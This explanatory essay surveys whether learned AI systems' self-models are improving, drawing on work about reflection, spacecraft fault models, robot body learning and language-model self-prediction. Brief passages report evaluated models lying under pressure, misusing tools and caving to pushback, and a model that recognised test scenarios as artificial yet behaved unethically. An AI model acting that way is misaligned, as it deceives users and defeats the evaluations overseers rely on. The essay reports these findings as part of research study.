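# Is the self-modelling gap in learned AI widening or closing?

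## What a self-model is and what the gap measures

A self-model is a system's internal representation of itself that it uses to predict, explain or control itself. A robot arm has a simple one if it stores the lengths of its own segments and uses them to calculate where its gripper will end up. If an engineer types in those lengths, the arm has an explicit self-representation, meaning a self-model in a form its designers can read. In most current AI systems, a training algorithm instead adjusts the weights of a neural network (its numerical parameters, often billions of them) until the network's outputs score well on many examples or tasks. Nobody has to write a description of the finished system for it to consult, and training may or may not produce a self-model inside the network.

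The self-modelling gap is the difference between the facts about a system that determine its behaviour and the ones that the system represents and can use. On one reading of recent trends, the gap is widening because end-to-end training keeps removing the self-descriptions that engineers once built in. This method trains one network from raw input to final output, with no hand-designed modules in between. On the opposite reading, the gap is closing because learned models of the world, language models' knowledge of themselves and agents that read their own code supply new self-descriptions. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but a good deal of it is about what the words mean, which is easier to clear up.

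### Self-models, world models and self-description

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Minsky defined an object A* as a model of A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A* to answer questions about A. In his account, a man answers questions about the world using an internal model of it, W*. Since the man is part of the world, W* can contain a smaller model of him, M*, which he uses to answer ordinary questions about himself, such as how tall he is. To answer questions about what kind of thing he is, he uses a model of M*.

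Minsky treats modelling as a relation between a model, the thing modelled and a user, and people forget the user when they discuss self-models. If a researcher can decode a network's next move from a pattern in its activations, that pattern is a model of the network for the researcher. It becomes a self-model only if a later step in the network's own computation uses it.

A world model often means a learned representation that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a weaker definition, in which a simple function, such as a linear one, can map the network's internal activity to a simplified description of the world, whether or not the network can simulate the effects of actions. The definition concerns the network's internals rather than its accuracy, since a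 lookup table could play perfect tic-tac-toe without containing anything one would want to call a model of the game. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network works out the robot's position on a floor plan from camera images, then uses that position to produce motor commands. Because the position is a fact about the robot, the example shows that a world model can include the system as one object among others and still leave out the process that turns camera images into motor commands.

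*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how twelve language-model configurations behaved on nine evaluations, including caving to pushback, misusing a tool and lying under pressure, and asked each model to predict how often it would show each behaviour. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their measured behaviour (+0.04). Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at +0.28. Fluent first-person prose can evidently come from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. This result covers only what models can put into words, and a network could still have a representation of itself that steers its output but never appears in its answers.

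None of these definitions requires consciousness. Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, uses the self-model to explain the conscious self, but even in his theory parts of it can be unconscious and still control the organism. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, set subjective experience aside because it has no accepted third-person test. They study a "functional self", the capacity to tell information that belongs to one's own role from information that comes from elsewhere, which they could test. In seven configurations of six open-weight models, they edited the few directions of internal activity that mark a message as the model's own, and the rate at which the models claimed their own messages fell to at most 0.07. This is evidence that the models had this representation and used it, whether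 or not they have experiences.

### Four targets

A system might model at least four things about itself: its behaviour, its situation, its internal states and its implementation. The implementation consists of the system's weights, architecture, code, memory, tools and hardware. For a language model that acts as an agent, it includes the harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory around the network.

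| Target | A question about a household robot | A question about a language model | What would check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Will it turn back at a dark doorway? | How often does it drop a correct answer under pushback? | A record of what it did |
| Situation | Is it on a test track or in a home? | Is the current conversation a test or real use? | The operator's records |
| Internal states | How uncertain is its position estimate right now? | Which sub-network handled the word "cat"? | A log of the computation |
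| Implementation | Which processor runs its controller? | How many layers does it have, and which tools? | Code, weight file, hardware |

Researchers usually discuss the second row as situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. The last two rows are distinct, though easy to confuse, because internal states change from one word or movement to the next, while the implementation stays the same until someone alters it.

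Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, gives the clearest example of a question about internal states. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router at each layer sends every token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Anyone with full access to the computation can look up which expert the router at layer 17 ranked highest for "cat". The text the model produces does not show this, and a blind guess is right one time in 256 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Geiping argues that ordinary training never lets a model observe such states, although the information is inside it. He compares the missing ability to proprioception, the bodily sense of where one's limbs are, which can be wrong in ways that other people can check. His definition also requires the report to change when the state changes, even if the visible text stays the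 same. This causal condition would also work for the other targets.

Success on one target is weak evidence of success on the others. A language model could give its layer count from documentation in its training data but have no access to what those layers are doing. A robot could track its battery and joint angles closely without representing that it always turns left when stuck.

All four also assume that it is clear what "itself" covers, but this is less clear for software than for a robot arm. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, say that "I" could refer to a model's weights, running process, family of versions, goal or preferences.

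### Three models of one robot

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, usually pictures an agent that sends out actions and an environment that sends back observations. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, separate three predictive models that fit this picture, each of which also takes the history so far into account:

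- the environment model, P(observations | actions), predicts what the agent will observe, given what it does;
- the agent model, P(actions | observations), predicts what the agent will do, given what it observes;
- the joint model, P(actions, observations), predicts the whole sequence of both, as agent and environment produce it together.

Two invented robots illustrate the difference. Each can move between two rooms, one lit and one dark. At each step it either stays or crosses to the other room, and then its light sensor gives a reading that is right nine times in ten. Each robot is now in the lit room, and its last reading was "light". The robots have identical bodies but different policies. A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. Robot A tends to seek the dark, and robot B tends to stay where it is.

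| Invented probabilities for the next step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment model: "light" after staying | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Environment model: "light" after crossing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent model: crosses | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Joint model: crosses, then reads "dark" | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Joint model: stays, then reads "light" | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

The environment model is perfect, and it is the same in both columns. A robot equipped with it could not use it to work out which of the two robots it was, because the model takes actions as inputs, written to the right of the bar, and does not represent how they are chosen. This is not a defect for planning, since the model can still be used to predict what would happen if the robot crossed and what would happen if it stayed.

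The environment model "contains nothing about the agent" only in the sense that it leaves out whatever issues the commands. An action in this scheme is a command to the motors. If the left wheel slips, the slip happens after the command, so it counts as part of the environment, and a perfect environment model will include it. The environment model also covers much of what roboticists call a self-model, such as a learned model of how an arm moves.

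The agent model also leaves things out, because it covers only behaviour. If we replaced robot A's network with a printed table listing the same probabilities for every history, the agent model would not change, even though the implementation would be very different. Both the agent model and the joint model reflect internal states and implementation only where they affect what the robot does.

The models can also differ greatly in size. Baltieri and colleagues describe an environment with one hidden bit, which one action re-randomises and the other holds fixed while noisy evidence about it accumulates. Predicting what happens under every possible sequence of actions takes infinitely many states, because the bit could be held for any length of time. When the environment is coupled to a controller that has three memory modes and never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it, the joint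 process needs only five states. A compact model learned from a robot's own experience may therefore describe the robot and its world together along the paths the robot takes, but contain little information about the world off those paths. Baltieri and colleagues also prove theorems about when one kind of model determines another. For the self-modelling gap, the main point is that a state that is enough to predict future observations may not be enough to predict the agent's own future actions.

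### Embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is a well-known statement of the worry behind all this, written before the current wave of language-model agents. It describes two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it through a screen and affects it through a controller, can hold the entire game in his mind, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about herself and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Most formal theory of rational action describes agents like Alexei. The extreme case is AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent.

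Emmy is part of the world, so modelling the world in every detail would mean modelling herself completely too. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head", so she has to use a coarser model in which she appears as one more object with a rough description. Mistakes in that description are mistakes about the world. If somebody can edit her memory, or if a second copy of her is running, facts about how she is built are part of the problem she is trying to solve.

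Whether an agent has a self-model matters most when it faces a copy of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that hold beliefs only about their environment with agents that also predict their own actions (self-prediction). A self-predicting agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, and so cooperate. Causal decision theory ignores that evidence and recommends defection, so whether cooperating is rational remains in dispute. But an agent with no representation of its own decision-making can't consider the inference at all.

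*Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of theoretical obstacles. It shows that self-models matter because an agent that is part of the world it acts in can use facts about itself. The survey contains no measurements of trained systems, so it isn't evidence that learned agents model themselves badly.

### Why a complete self-model is not the standard

If no agent can contain a complete model of itself, then judging systems by that standard makes the question trivial, because every system has a gap. But "complete" covers two demands, and only one of them is impossible to meet.

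A program can contain its own full text. Minsky pointed out that one can build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, that prints an entire description of itself and still has capacity left for any other computation. The technique, called quining, is to store a template once and use it twice, as instructions and as the data those instructions copy. Demski and Garrabrant use it in an example where an agent and its universe refer to each other's source code. Their remark about heads concerns something bigger, a model of the agent and its surroundings in every detail as events unfold. Minsky made nearly the same distinction. Given enough memory, a machine can examine a recorded earlier state of itself, but it cannot analyse each step as it takes it, because it would never get past the first one.

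A system that has its own program text may also be unable to predict what the program will do. Suppose the two-room robot had a predictor that always announced its next move in advance, and the robot was wired to do the opposite. It would cross when the predictor announced "stay" and stay when it announced "cross", so the predictor would be wrong either way. Seth Lloyd's *A Turing test for free will* (2013) makes this kind of argument precise for deciders, which are programs that take in a decision problem and either answer yes or no or never reach an answer. Without a time limit, no algorithm can predict what every decider will decide, for the same reason that no algorithm can tell whether every program will halt. With a limit of T steps, prediction becomes possible in principle but can take a lot of computation. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) restates the result by saying that any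 general method for working out what a decider does in time T must, for some decisions, take longer than T, and in those cases the system has to run before its decision can be known.

The words "general" and "some" limit what the theorem rules out. A particular system can still be easy to predict, and most useful self-knowledge is of this easy kind. Robot B could store "usually stays in a lit room" and be right four times out of five with almost no memory or computation.

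Perfect self-prediction might not even be welcome. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Let A be the event that it takes the ten and B some good consequence. An agent already certain that it will take the five has P(A) = 0, and when it tries to work out how good the alternative would have been it gets

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0,

which is undefined. Too much certainty about one's own choice can wreck the reasoning that was supposed to produce the choice. So the sensible standard is partial: of the facts that make a difference to what a system does, how many does it represent at a level coarse enough to use?

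### What "widening" means

Even with that standard fixed, whether the gap is widening or closing depends on how it is measured. Let N be the number of behaviour-relevant facts about a system and R the number it represents and can use. The absolute gap is N − R. The relative gap is that difference as a share of N, or (N − R)/N. The figures below are invented.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
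| Relevant facts (N) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Represented facts (R) | 20 | 300 |
| Absolute gap (N − R) | 80 | 700 |
| Relative gap ((N − R)/N) | 80% | 70% |

The newer system represents fifteen times as much about itself, its unrepresented share has shrunk, and there are almost nine times as many facts about it that it does not represent. Someone who says the gap is widening and someone who says it is closing can both be right about this pair.

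The two measures disagree for many other numbers too. The newer system must represent at least 200 of its 1,000 facts to keep the relative gap from growing, and at least 920 to keep the absolute gap from growing. Between those figures, the relative gap shrinks while the absolute gap grows, and this range is very wide when systems grow quickly. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. An engineer worried about surprises might care about the 700 unrepresented facts, since the system's self-model gives no warning about any of them. The share of facts represented is the better guide to whether self-knowledge is keeping pace with complexity.

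Both counts wrongly treat all facts as equally important. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the older system's 20 facts predict 60% of its choices and the newer system's 300 predict only 40%. Then the relative gap has narrowed by number of facts but widened by share of choices predicted. The result also depends on how finely we divide the facts. If every weight is a separate fact, N is in the billions and R is close to zero for every system built so far.

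Since nobody can list the facts, studies have to estimate how much there was to know. For behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar compute 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between a model's measured behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. The result is roughly the share of a model's reliable variation that is specific to it. On capability questions the share is about 0.04, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. A self-knowledge test built on those questions could therefore measure almost nothing specific to the model, however well or badly the model knew itself. On tests of whether agents keep to a policy during a task, the share reaches about 0.97. Blandfort and Pawar caution that the figure is an upper bound, since some of the variation specific to a model may be stable but impossible for the model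 to report.

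## The case that the gap is widening

No single work sets out the whole case that the gap is widening. The parts come from programming-language research, spacecraft engineering, a short essay on the history of AI and an old dispute about whether a network can know anything about itself once its training has stopped. Together they make an argument with five steps:

1. Some hand-designed systems carried readable descriptions of themselves.
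2. In the long run, methods that rely on computation beat methods that rely on built-in knowledge.
3. A self-description is built-in knowledge, so engineers drop it along with the rest.
4. Nothing in the training objective, the score that training tries to improve, puts it back.
5. The systems keep growing, so there is more and more to describe.

Each step is at least partly true. The main problem is the unstated inference that a system has no self-description if nobody built one into it.

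### Descriptions that engineers wrote

The purest example is 3-Lisp, a programming language in which a running program could inspect and change its own execution. Smith (1982) worked out what this requires and built the language in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*.

An ordinary Lisp program runs inside an interpreter, a second program that works out the value of each expression. The interpreter keeps two kinds of information that the first program cannot access. The environment lists what each name currently stands for, and the continuation records what should happen to the result next. For example, while the interpreter works out the 2 + 3 in 10 × (2 + 3), the continuation is "multiply this by ten, then finish".

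3-Lisp gives programmers access to those notes by letting them mark a procedure as reflective (des Rivières, 1983, *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*). When a program calls a reflective procedure, the procedure receives the unprocessed expression, along with the current environment and continuation. Even the ordinary "if" works this way. It receives a condition and two branches, works out the condition, and passes on only the branch it selects. A reflective procedure can also discard the continuation it receives and use another. In the arithmetic example, it could replace "multiply this by ten, then finish" with "finish", and the program would return 5 instead of 50.

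Smith holds that a self-description must be causally connected to the process it describes, in both directions. He gives the example of a canoeist who falls into a river and works out that he should have leaned downstream. The canoeist has to remember what he was doing before he capsized in order to analyse it, and the analysis is useful only if it changes how he paddles. 3-Lisp meets this condition because its programs can read their own execution state, change it, and resume from the changed version.

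The interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so another copy must run it, and another copy must run that one, without end. Real computers can run 3-Lisp because nearly all of the levels run only the standard interpreter code, and an implementation needs to create only as many levels as a program uses. Friedman, a computer scientist at Indiana University, also modelled a useful form of reflection without any such tower of interpreters. 3-Lisp's self-description was still partial. Des Rivières lists error handling, input and output, and reclaiming unused memory among the things that stay hidden, and Smith points out that running 3-Lisp did not make his PDP-10 computer reflective.

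NASA engineers wanted a self-description for the more practical reason that nobody can reach a spacecraft when it breaks down. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) presented Livingstone, a program that finds faults by reasoning from a model of the spacecraft's components. The model gives each component a few possible modes. For example, a valve driver, the unit that operates a valve, can be on, off, resettable or failed. If it is on and receives the command "open", it sends "open" to the valve, and if it is off, it sends nothing. At every step a component either behaves normally or fails, and the model describes both.

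Livingstone checks the outgoing commands and incoming sensor readings against this model, and keeps the combinations of modes that fit. If the driver is on and the command "open" goes out but no fuel flows, the combination in which everything works no longer fits, but those with a failed driver or a stuck valve do. Livingstone picks the most likely combination, then uses the same model to look for a repair. In an example from the Cassini spacecraft, the left main engine overheats and stops producing enough thrust. The best remedy is to fire the two single-use valves that lead to the right engine and open the remaining ordinary valves on that side.

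Livingstone flew on the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in May 1999 as part of an experimental control system called Remote Agent. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how it would handle the camera. When Remote Agent sends the command to switch the camera on, Livingstone predicts what the switch sensor and the current sensor should read. If the readings differ, it works out the most likely fault and proposes a remedy, such as a reset or a second attempt. If every remedy fails, it marks the camera as unusable, and Remote Agent makes a new plan without it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* that the software also distinguished a faulty sensor from a faulty device during simulated failures on 21 May. NASA later tried a more powerful version on the satellite Earth Observing-1, as Space.com reported in *Artificial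 Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*.

These systems make a poor baseline, though, because their makers built them as exceptions. Smith describes the typical computer system of his day as "thoroughly lacking in self-knowledge". Bernard and colleagues contrast Remote Agent with traditional software, which carries out instructions without representing what they are meant to achieve. The typical program of 1982 or 1999 therefore had very little self-description to lose. The argument is stronger for robots and vehicles, whose engineers routinely wrote down the machine's geometry.

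Livingstone's model also left out the part of the system that made the decisions. In Baltieri and colleagues' terms, it modelled the environment but not the agent. On the second day of the flight, engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as planned. Two parts of its plan-execution code were each waiting for a signal from the other because of a timing error, which had not occurred on the ground despite thousands of chances. Livingstone modelled devices such as the camera and its switches, but not the code that issued the commands, so people had to find the fault.

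### Sutton's bitter lesson

Hand-written models also take a lot of work. Over two years the Remote Agent team filed 580 problem reports. Of these, 233 were about the planner, and about 45% of those concerned its model of the spacecraft. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that this kind of work loses in the long run to methods that exploit more computation. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but over a single research project it looks roughly constant, so building in what people know about the problem seems the best way to improve a system. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and the built-in knowledge complicates the system and makes it harder to exploit extra computation.

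Sutton's evidence comes from the history of AI. In 1997, a program that relied on deep search beat the chess champion Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed searches for edges and similar features.

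His second lesson is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He concludes that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and should build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. The widening argument extends this lesson to the system itself, so that engineers shouldn't write down what the robot is like either.

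Sutton never makes that addition, and there are reasons to hesitate over it. Everything on his list belongs to what he calls the outside world, which he says is endlessly complex. The length of a robot's forearm is a single number that the engineer knows exactly, and nothing in the history of chess or speech recognition suggests that a robot does better by having to discover it. The lesson fits much better with how a trained network will behave, which is too complicated to write down, but engineers never had a description of that behaviour to drop.

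### What end-to-end training removed

Engineers have dropped even simple descriptions of the machine itself, because a network replaced the modules that contained them. In a conventional self-driving car, separate modules estimate the car's position, plan a path, and control the steering and brakes. The planning module needs a vehicle model to rule out paths the car can't follow. This model is a short list of facts, such as the distance between the axles and the tightest possible turn. An end-to-end system maps camera images straight to a path or to steering commands, and need not contain such a list. When Tesla released version 12 of its driver-assistance software in 2024, it announced that a single network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets. The announcement didn't itemise the deleted code, so it is only a reasonable guess that the code included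 a vehicle model.

Robots make it easier to see what has been lost. A conventional robot arm has a motion planner, which uses the lengths of the arm's segments and the limits of its joints to find a movement that reaches the target. It also has a collision checker, which uses the same geometry to reject movements that would make the arm hit the table or itself. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into motor commands. In π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025 for household chores in unfamiliar homes, the network sends target positions to simple feedback controllers without a motion planner or collision checker. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, extended the approach to the whole body in January 2026 with Helix 02. The company said that a small network had replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written C++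 for balance and movement. Such code normally contains the masses and lengths of the robot's limbs.

Both companies' networks still receive some information about the robot itself, from sensors in its joints. Figure also trained its balance network in a simulator, which needs a description of the robot's body to run. That description is now in the training software, where engineers can read it but the running robot can't access it.

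### Training that ends before use

The usual training objectives don't restore what engineers removed. A robot policy that learns by imitation scores better when its commands are closer to a human operator's, and a language model scores better when it assigns a higher probability to the word that comes next. Neither score includes a term for accurate self-description. A self-model might still improve the score indirectly, so the missing term shows only that training doesn't directly reward one.

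A stronger, structural argument is that a trained network has no opportunity to observe itself. The training algorithm reads and adjusts the weights, but the network never receives them as input or observes the process that produced them. Developers then freeze the weights, so nothing that happens in use changes them. Any texts about AI systems that the network learned from described earlier systems, because the finished one did not yet exist.

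An early version of this argument concerned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. According to this argument, a network trained on texts about its own type of network might learn to represent such networks, but this would be just another topic in its data, with no special influence on its behaviour. In Smith's terms, it would be a self-description without a causal connection. A more recent version concerns selves rather than self-models. On this view, a system that stops learning before anyone uses it can't develop a lasting identity, because a self forms through continuing experience, in which each event changes how the system handles the next and the order of events matters.

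These arguments establish less than they seem to. People never observe their own synapses, yet they know a good deal about their habits. A network that has never observed its weights lacks facts about its implementation, but it could still represent its behaviour or its situation. Freezing the weights even makes part of the task easier, because the system will keep the same habits in the same circumstances. A description that was accurate at the end of training stays accurate, whereas a system that keeps learning has to keep revising its description.

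A model with frozen weights can also have temporary states. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), a paper about consciousness, defines a condition in which one internal event changes a state of the system and that state influences a later event. The state can fade afterwards, so the condition doesn't require lasting learning. A language model's output follows this sequence, because each word it produces becomes input for the next. But the paper also requires the state to be about the system itself, and feeding output back as input doesn't guarantee that.

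### A growing target

If systems did stop gaining knowledge of themselves, growth alone would widen the gap. Livingstone's valve driver has four modes, six possible incoming commands and three possible outputs. This makes at most 72 combinations, all of which an engineer can check. A modern network can have billions of weights. With the invented figures from earlier, if a system still represented only 20 facts about itself while the relevant facts grew from 100 to 1,000, its relative gap would grow from 80% to 98%.

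However, more weights do not necessarily mean more relevant facts. A clumsy driving network may have dozens of odd habits that a full account would have to mention, while a larger and better one may just stay in its lane. The argument also depends on the number of represented facts growing more slowly than the number of relevant ones, which is plausible only if systems do not develop self-descriptions that nobody gave them.

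### From "not built in" to "absent"

*From Prediction to Self* (2026) offers a small counterexample. Its network starts with no model of the world and no representation of itself. Nobody programmed it to treat the events it causes differently from other events, yet after training it selected actions that kept the events it caused predictable. This is hard to explain unless something in the network reflects which events it caused, although the behaviour alone doesn't show what form that takes. The designers gave the network no description of itself, but they did give it a proprioceptive channel, an input that registers its own activity. Sutton wants systems to discover for themselves what engineers used to write down, so this result would presumably not surprise him.

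What a network can learn about itself depends on its inputs. A robot's cameras can capture its arms and its joint sensors register their movements, so removing the arm's dimensions from the code is weak evidence that the network lacks them. Camera images don't show how many layers the network has or which processor it runs on, and a robot will probably never represent such facts unless someone supplies them. The case for a widening gap is strongest for facts of this kind.

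Even where learning restores a self-description, engineers can no longer inspect and correct it line by line. This loss concerns people's access to the self-model, so it doesn't by itself widen the self-modelling gap, but it probably explains some of the worry. An engineer could find and correct a wrong rule for a valve in Livingstone. When a robot's network has learned the wrong length for its own forearm, there is no line to correct, and the engineer may not discover the error until the robot reaches for a cup and misses.

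## The case that the gap is closing

A robot whose code doesn't specify the length of its forearm still gets data about the forearm every time it reaches for a cup. Sutton objected to building knowledge into systems, but he wanted them to acquire it themselves, as agents that "can discover like we can". An agent is part of the world it learns about, so an agent with a good enough method of discovery should eventually learn about itself too. On this reading, end-to-end training removed some crude self-descriptions and replaced them with a process that can produce better ones.

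Sutton may not accept this conclusion for language models. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, the host reports that Sutton considers them a dead end, and says the best case for that view is that they can't learn on the job. The discovery argument best fits agents that keep learning while they act, but most current systems don't update their weights in use.

### Why a learner would model itself

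Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on learned world models, argued in an interview with the online magazine Inverse that it is efficient for a network to set aside a few neurons to represent the agent, and perhaps others for its hands and feet. A network that predicts its data well can also compress it, because a record can leave out whatever the network would have predicted. Short internal codes save the most space when they stand for things that recur often, and the agent is present in everything it does and observes.

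The two-room robots give an idea of the saving. Suppose each robot's next move is predictable four times in five. A network that knows nothing about the robot's habits needs one bit to record each choice between staying and crossing, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 steps. A network that has learned the habit needs an average of

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

per step, or about 722 bits altogether. Representing the habit is worthwhile if it takes up fewer than about 278 bits. But the network gains this only if it has to predict the actions, so the compression argument applies to joint models and agent models, not to environment models.

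Another reason is that competence seems to require a model of whatever the agent has to control. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this. Their agent receives a goal made up of sub-goals, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. Let n be the largest number of successive sub-goals it can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, which means that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Someone who knows only how the agent acts for each goal can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

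|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If it sets off to find the engineer, its choice is evidence that the repair is less likely to work, and many such choices together narrow down the probabilities. Suppose a command to the robot's arm works nine times in ten and δ is 0.1. The estimate of that success rate is off by at most 0.14 if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals in a row, and by at most 0.045 if it can handle 101. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even a perfect policy gives no useful estimate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything.

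This supports half of the argument that the gap is closing. The arm counts as part of the environment here, so an agent that is good at a wide range of tasks with its arm must have learned how the arm responds. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent models how it chooses its commands. It also shows that an observer can extract the world model, but not that the agent uses it.

### Bodies and limits

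In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) looked for knowledge of a robot's body inside a network that had no component for self-modelling. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then turn on the spot, then bob up and down, and repeated the cycle many times. They grouped neurons that tended to activate together and measured how well each group survived a change of task. The largest group scored an average of 16.9 percentage points higher on persistence than the rest, and grew to about 80 of the 150 neurons in the first layer. Networks that only ever learned to walk developed no comparable group. When the robot learned a new behaviour, freezing the stable group did less harm than freezing an equally large part of the rest, while damaging the stable group did more harm than damaging an equally large part of the rest.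 A six-legged robot and a robot arm showed the same separation between a stable group and the rest.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the stable group a "self" because, they argue, the agent is the only thing common to every task. But gravity and the floor were also common to the walking robot's tasks, and neurons that represent how to push off from a floor could pass the same tests. Training one body in several worlds and several bodies in one world would help separate these explanations.

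*Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence about bodies. A network received readings from a humanoid robot's 29 joints and images from a fixed camera, which showed the robot with either a person or, in simulation, an identical robot. The network learned to match the joint readings to the image from the same moment and to reject images from other moments. Only the robot's own body reliably matches its joint readings, so the network learned to pick it out without labels. It was right more than 99.5% of the time, even when the other body was identical. A second network then learned the three-dimensional shape of the robot's body in different poses from the outlines the first network had picked.

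The robot used this model to bring its hand close enough to switch on a lamp in 44 of 50 trials. It also planned a path through a hole in a board to a lamp on the other side, and succeeded in 10 of 14 settings. The learned self-model replaced the geometry that engineers used to enter by hand. But Chen and colleagues chose a training task that would produce a self-model, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

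An agent can also benefit from predicting its limits, because it can then tell when to change its approach. *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) describes a world model that learns to predict both the environment and the agent's ability to complete a task. Here too, the designers added the self-prediction objective themselves.

### Language models as self-predictors

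Language models have no bodies, but their outputs affect what they read next. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argued in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* that this should eventually make them model themselves, because a system that influences its own inputs can predict them better if it represents itself as one of their causes. They labelled this part speculative. At the time, developers trained language models occasionally and on old text, so a model rarely encountered the consequences of its own output. Kulveit and Hadshar expected this feedback loop to tighten as models gained live access to the internet and as more training text came from earlier models. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) also listed greater self-awareness as a possible consequence in *Predictive Minds*. The loop is now much tighter within a single task, since a coding agent can run the program it has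 just written and read the error message, although its weights don't change while it does this.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) adds a social reason. A chess player who has left a piece undefended may make the next move quickly, because a long pause would alert the opponent. To do this, the player has to model how the opponent sees them. The essay argues that language models face similar pressure during post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training rewards a model for satisfying people, who have expectations about the assistant. To represent those expectations, the model must to some extent represent itself. The essay predicts that models will develop coherent self-models "whether we directly optimise for this or not".

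The essay goes further and defines actions and goals as kinds of belief. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. For example, "I grab that glass of water" comes true because the person expects to do it. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". If language models work this way, they can't act without predicting themselves.

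The essay's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which in Google DeepMind's tests often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. The essay's explanation is that the model works out what kind of story it is in and continues it. This is reasonable, but to continue a story a network needs a model of the character, which need not be a model of the network. The essay also has no formal model yet, and its definition of a goal doesn't cover ambitions that look unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. A reader commented that every further level of "what they think I think" takes more computation. Beyond some level an agent does better to rely on a rough approximation of itself, so even a very capable agent would have an imperfect self-model.

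A bolder argument is that an agent can't cope with a changing or hostile environment unless it actively maintains a self. Thinking takes time, and an agent that thinks too long may lose to a faster opponent. An agent therefore needs a self to decide what is worth thinking about and to get its competing internal processes to cooperate, much as a firm saves its members from negotiating every transaction. A system that plays only one game might not need a self. On this view, current language models have only a fragile self. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can change their behaviour on unrelated tasks, and nothing maintains a stable identity while they run.

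This argument is speculative, and it uses "self" in a different sense. One of its examples is a bacterium, which uses feedback loops to keep its internal chemistry stable and itself distinct from its surroundings. It needs no representation of itself that it could use for prediction or explanation. If robust agents have to maintain themselves, they need self-regulation, and a self-model is only one way to achieve it.

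### Four routes and two objections

The closing argument says that self-models now come from four places.

| Route | What it could supply | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Learned world models | The body and the effects of actions | How the policy chooses actions |
| Text about AI systems | Typical behaviour, common situations, published facts about design | What is peculiar to this network |
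| Reports of internal states | Some current states, such as uncertainty | Most of the implementation |
| Access to the system's own code | Prompts, tools, memory and other parts of the harness | What the weights do |

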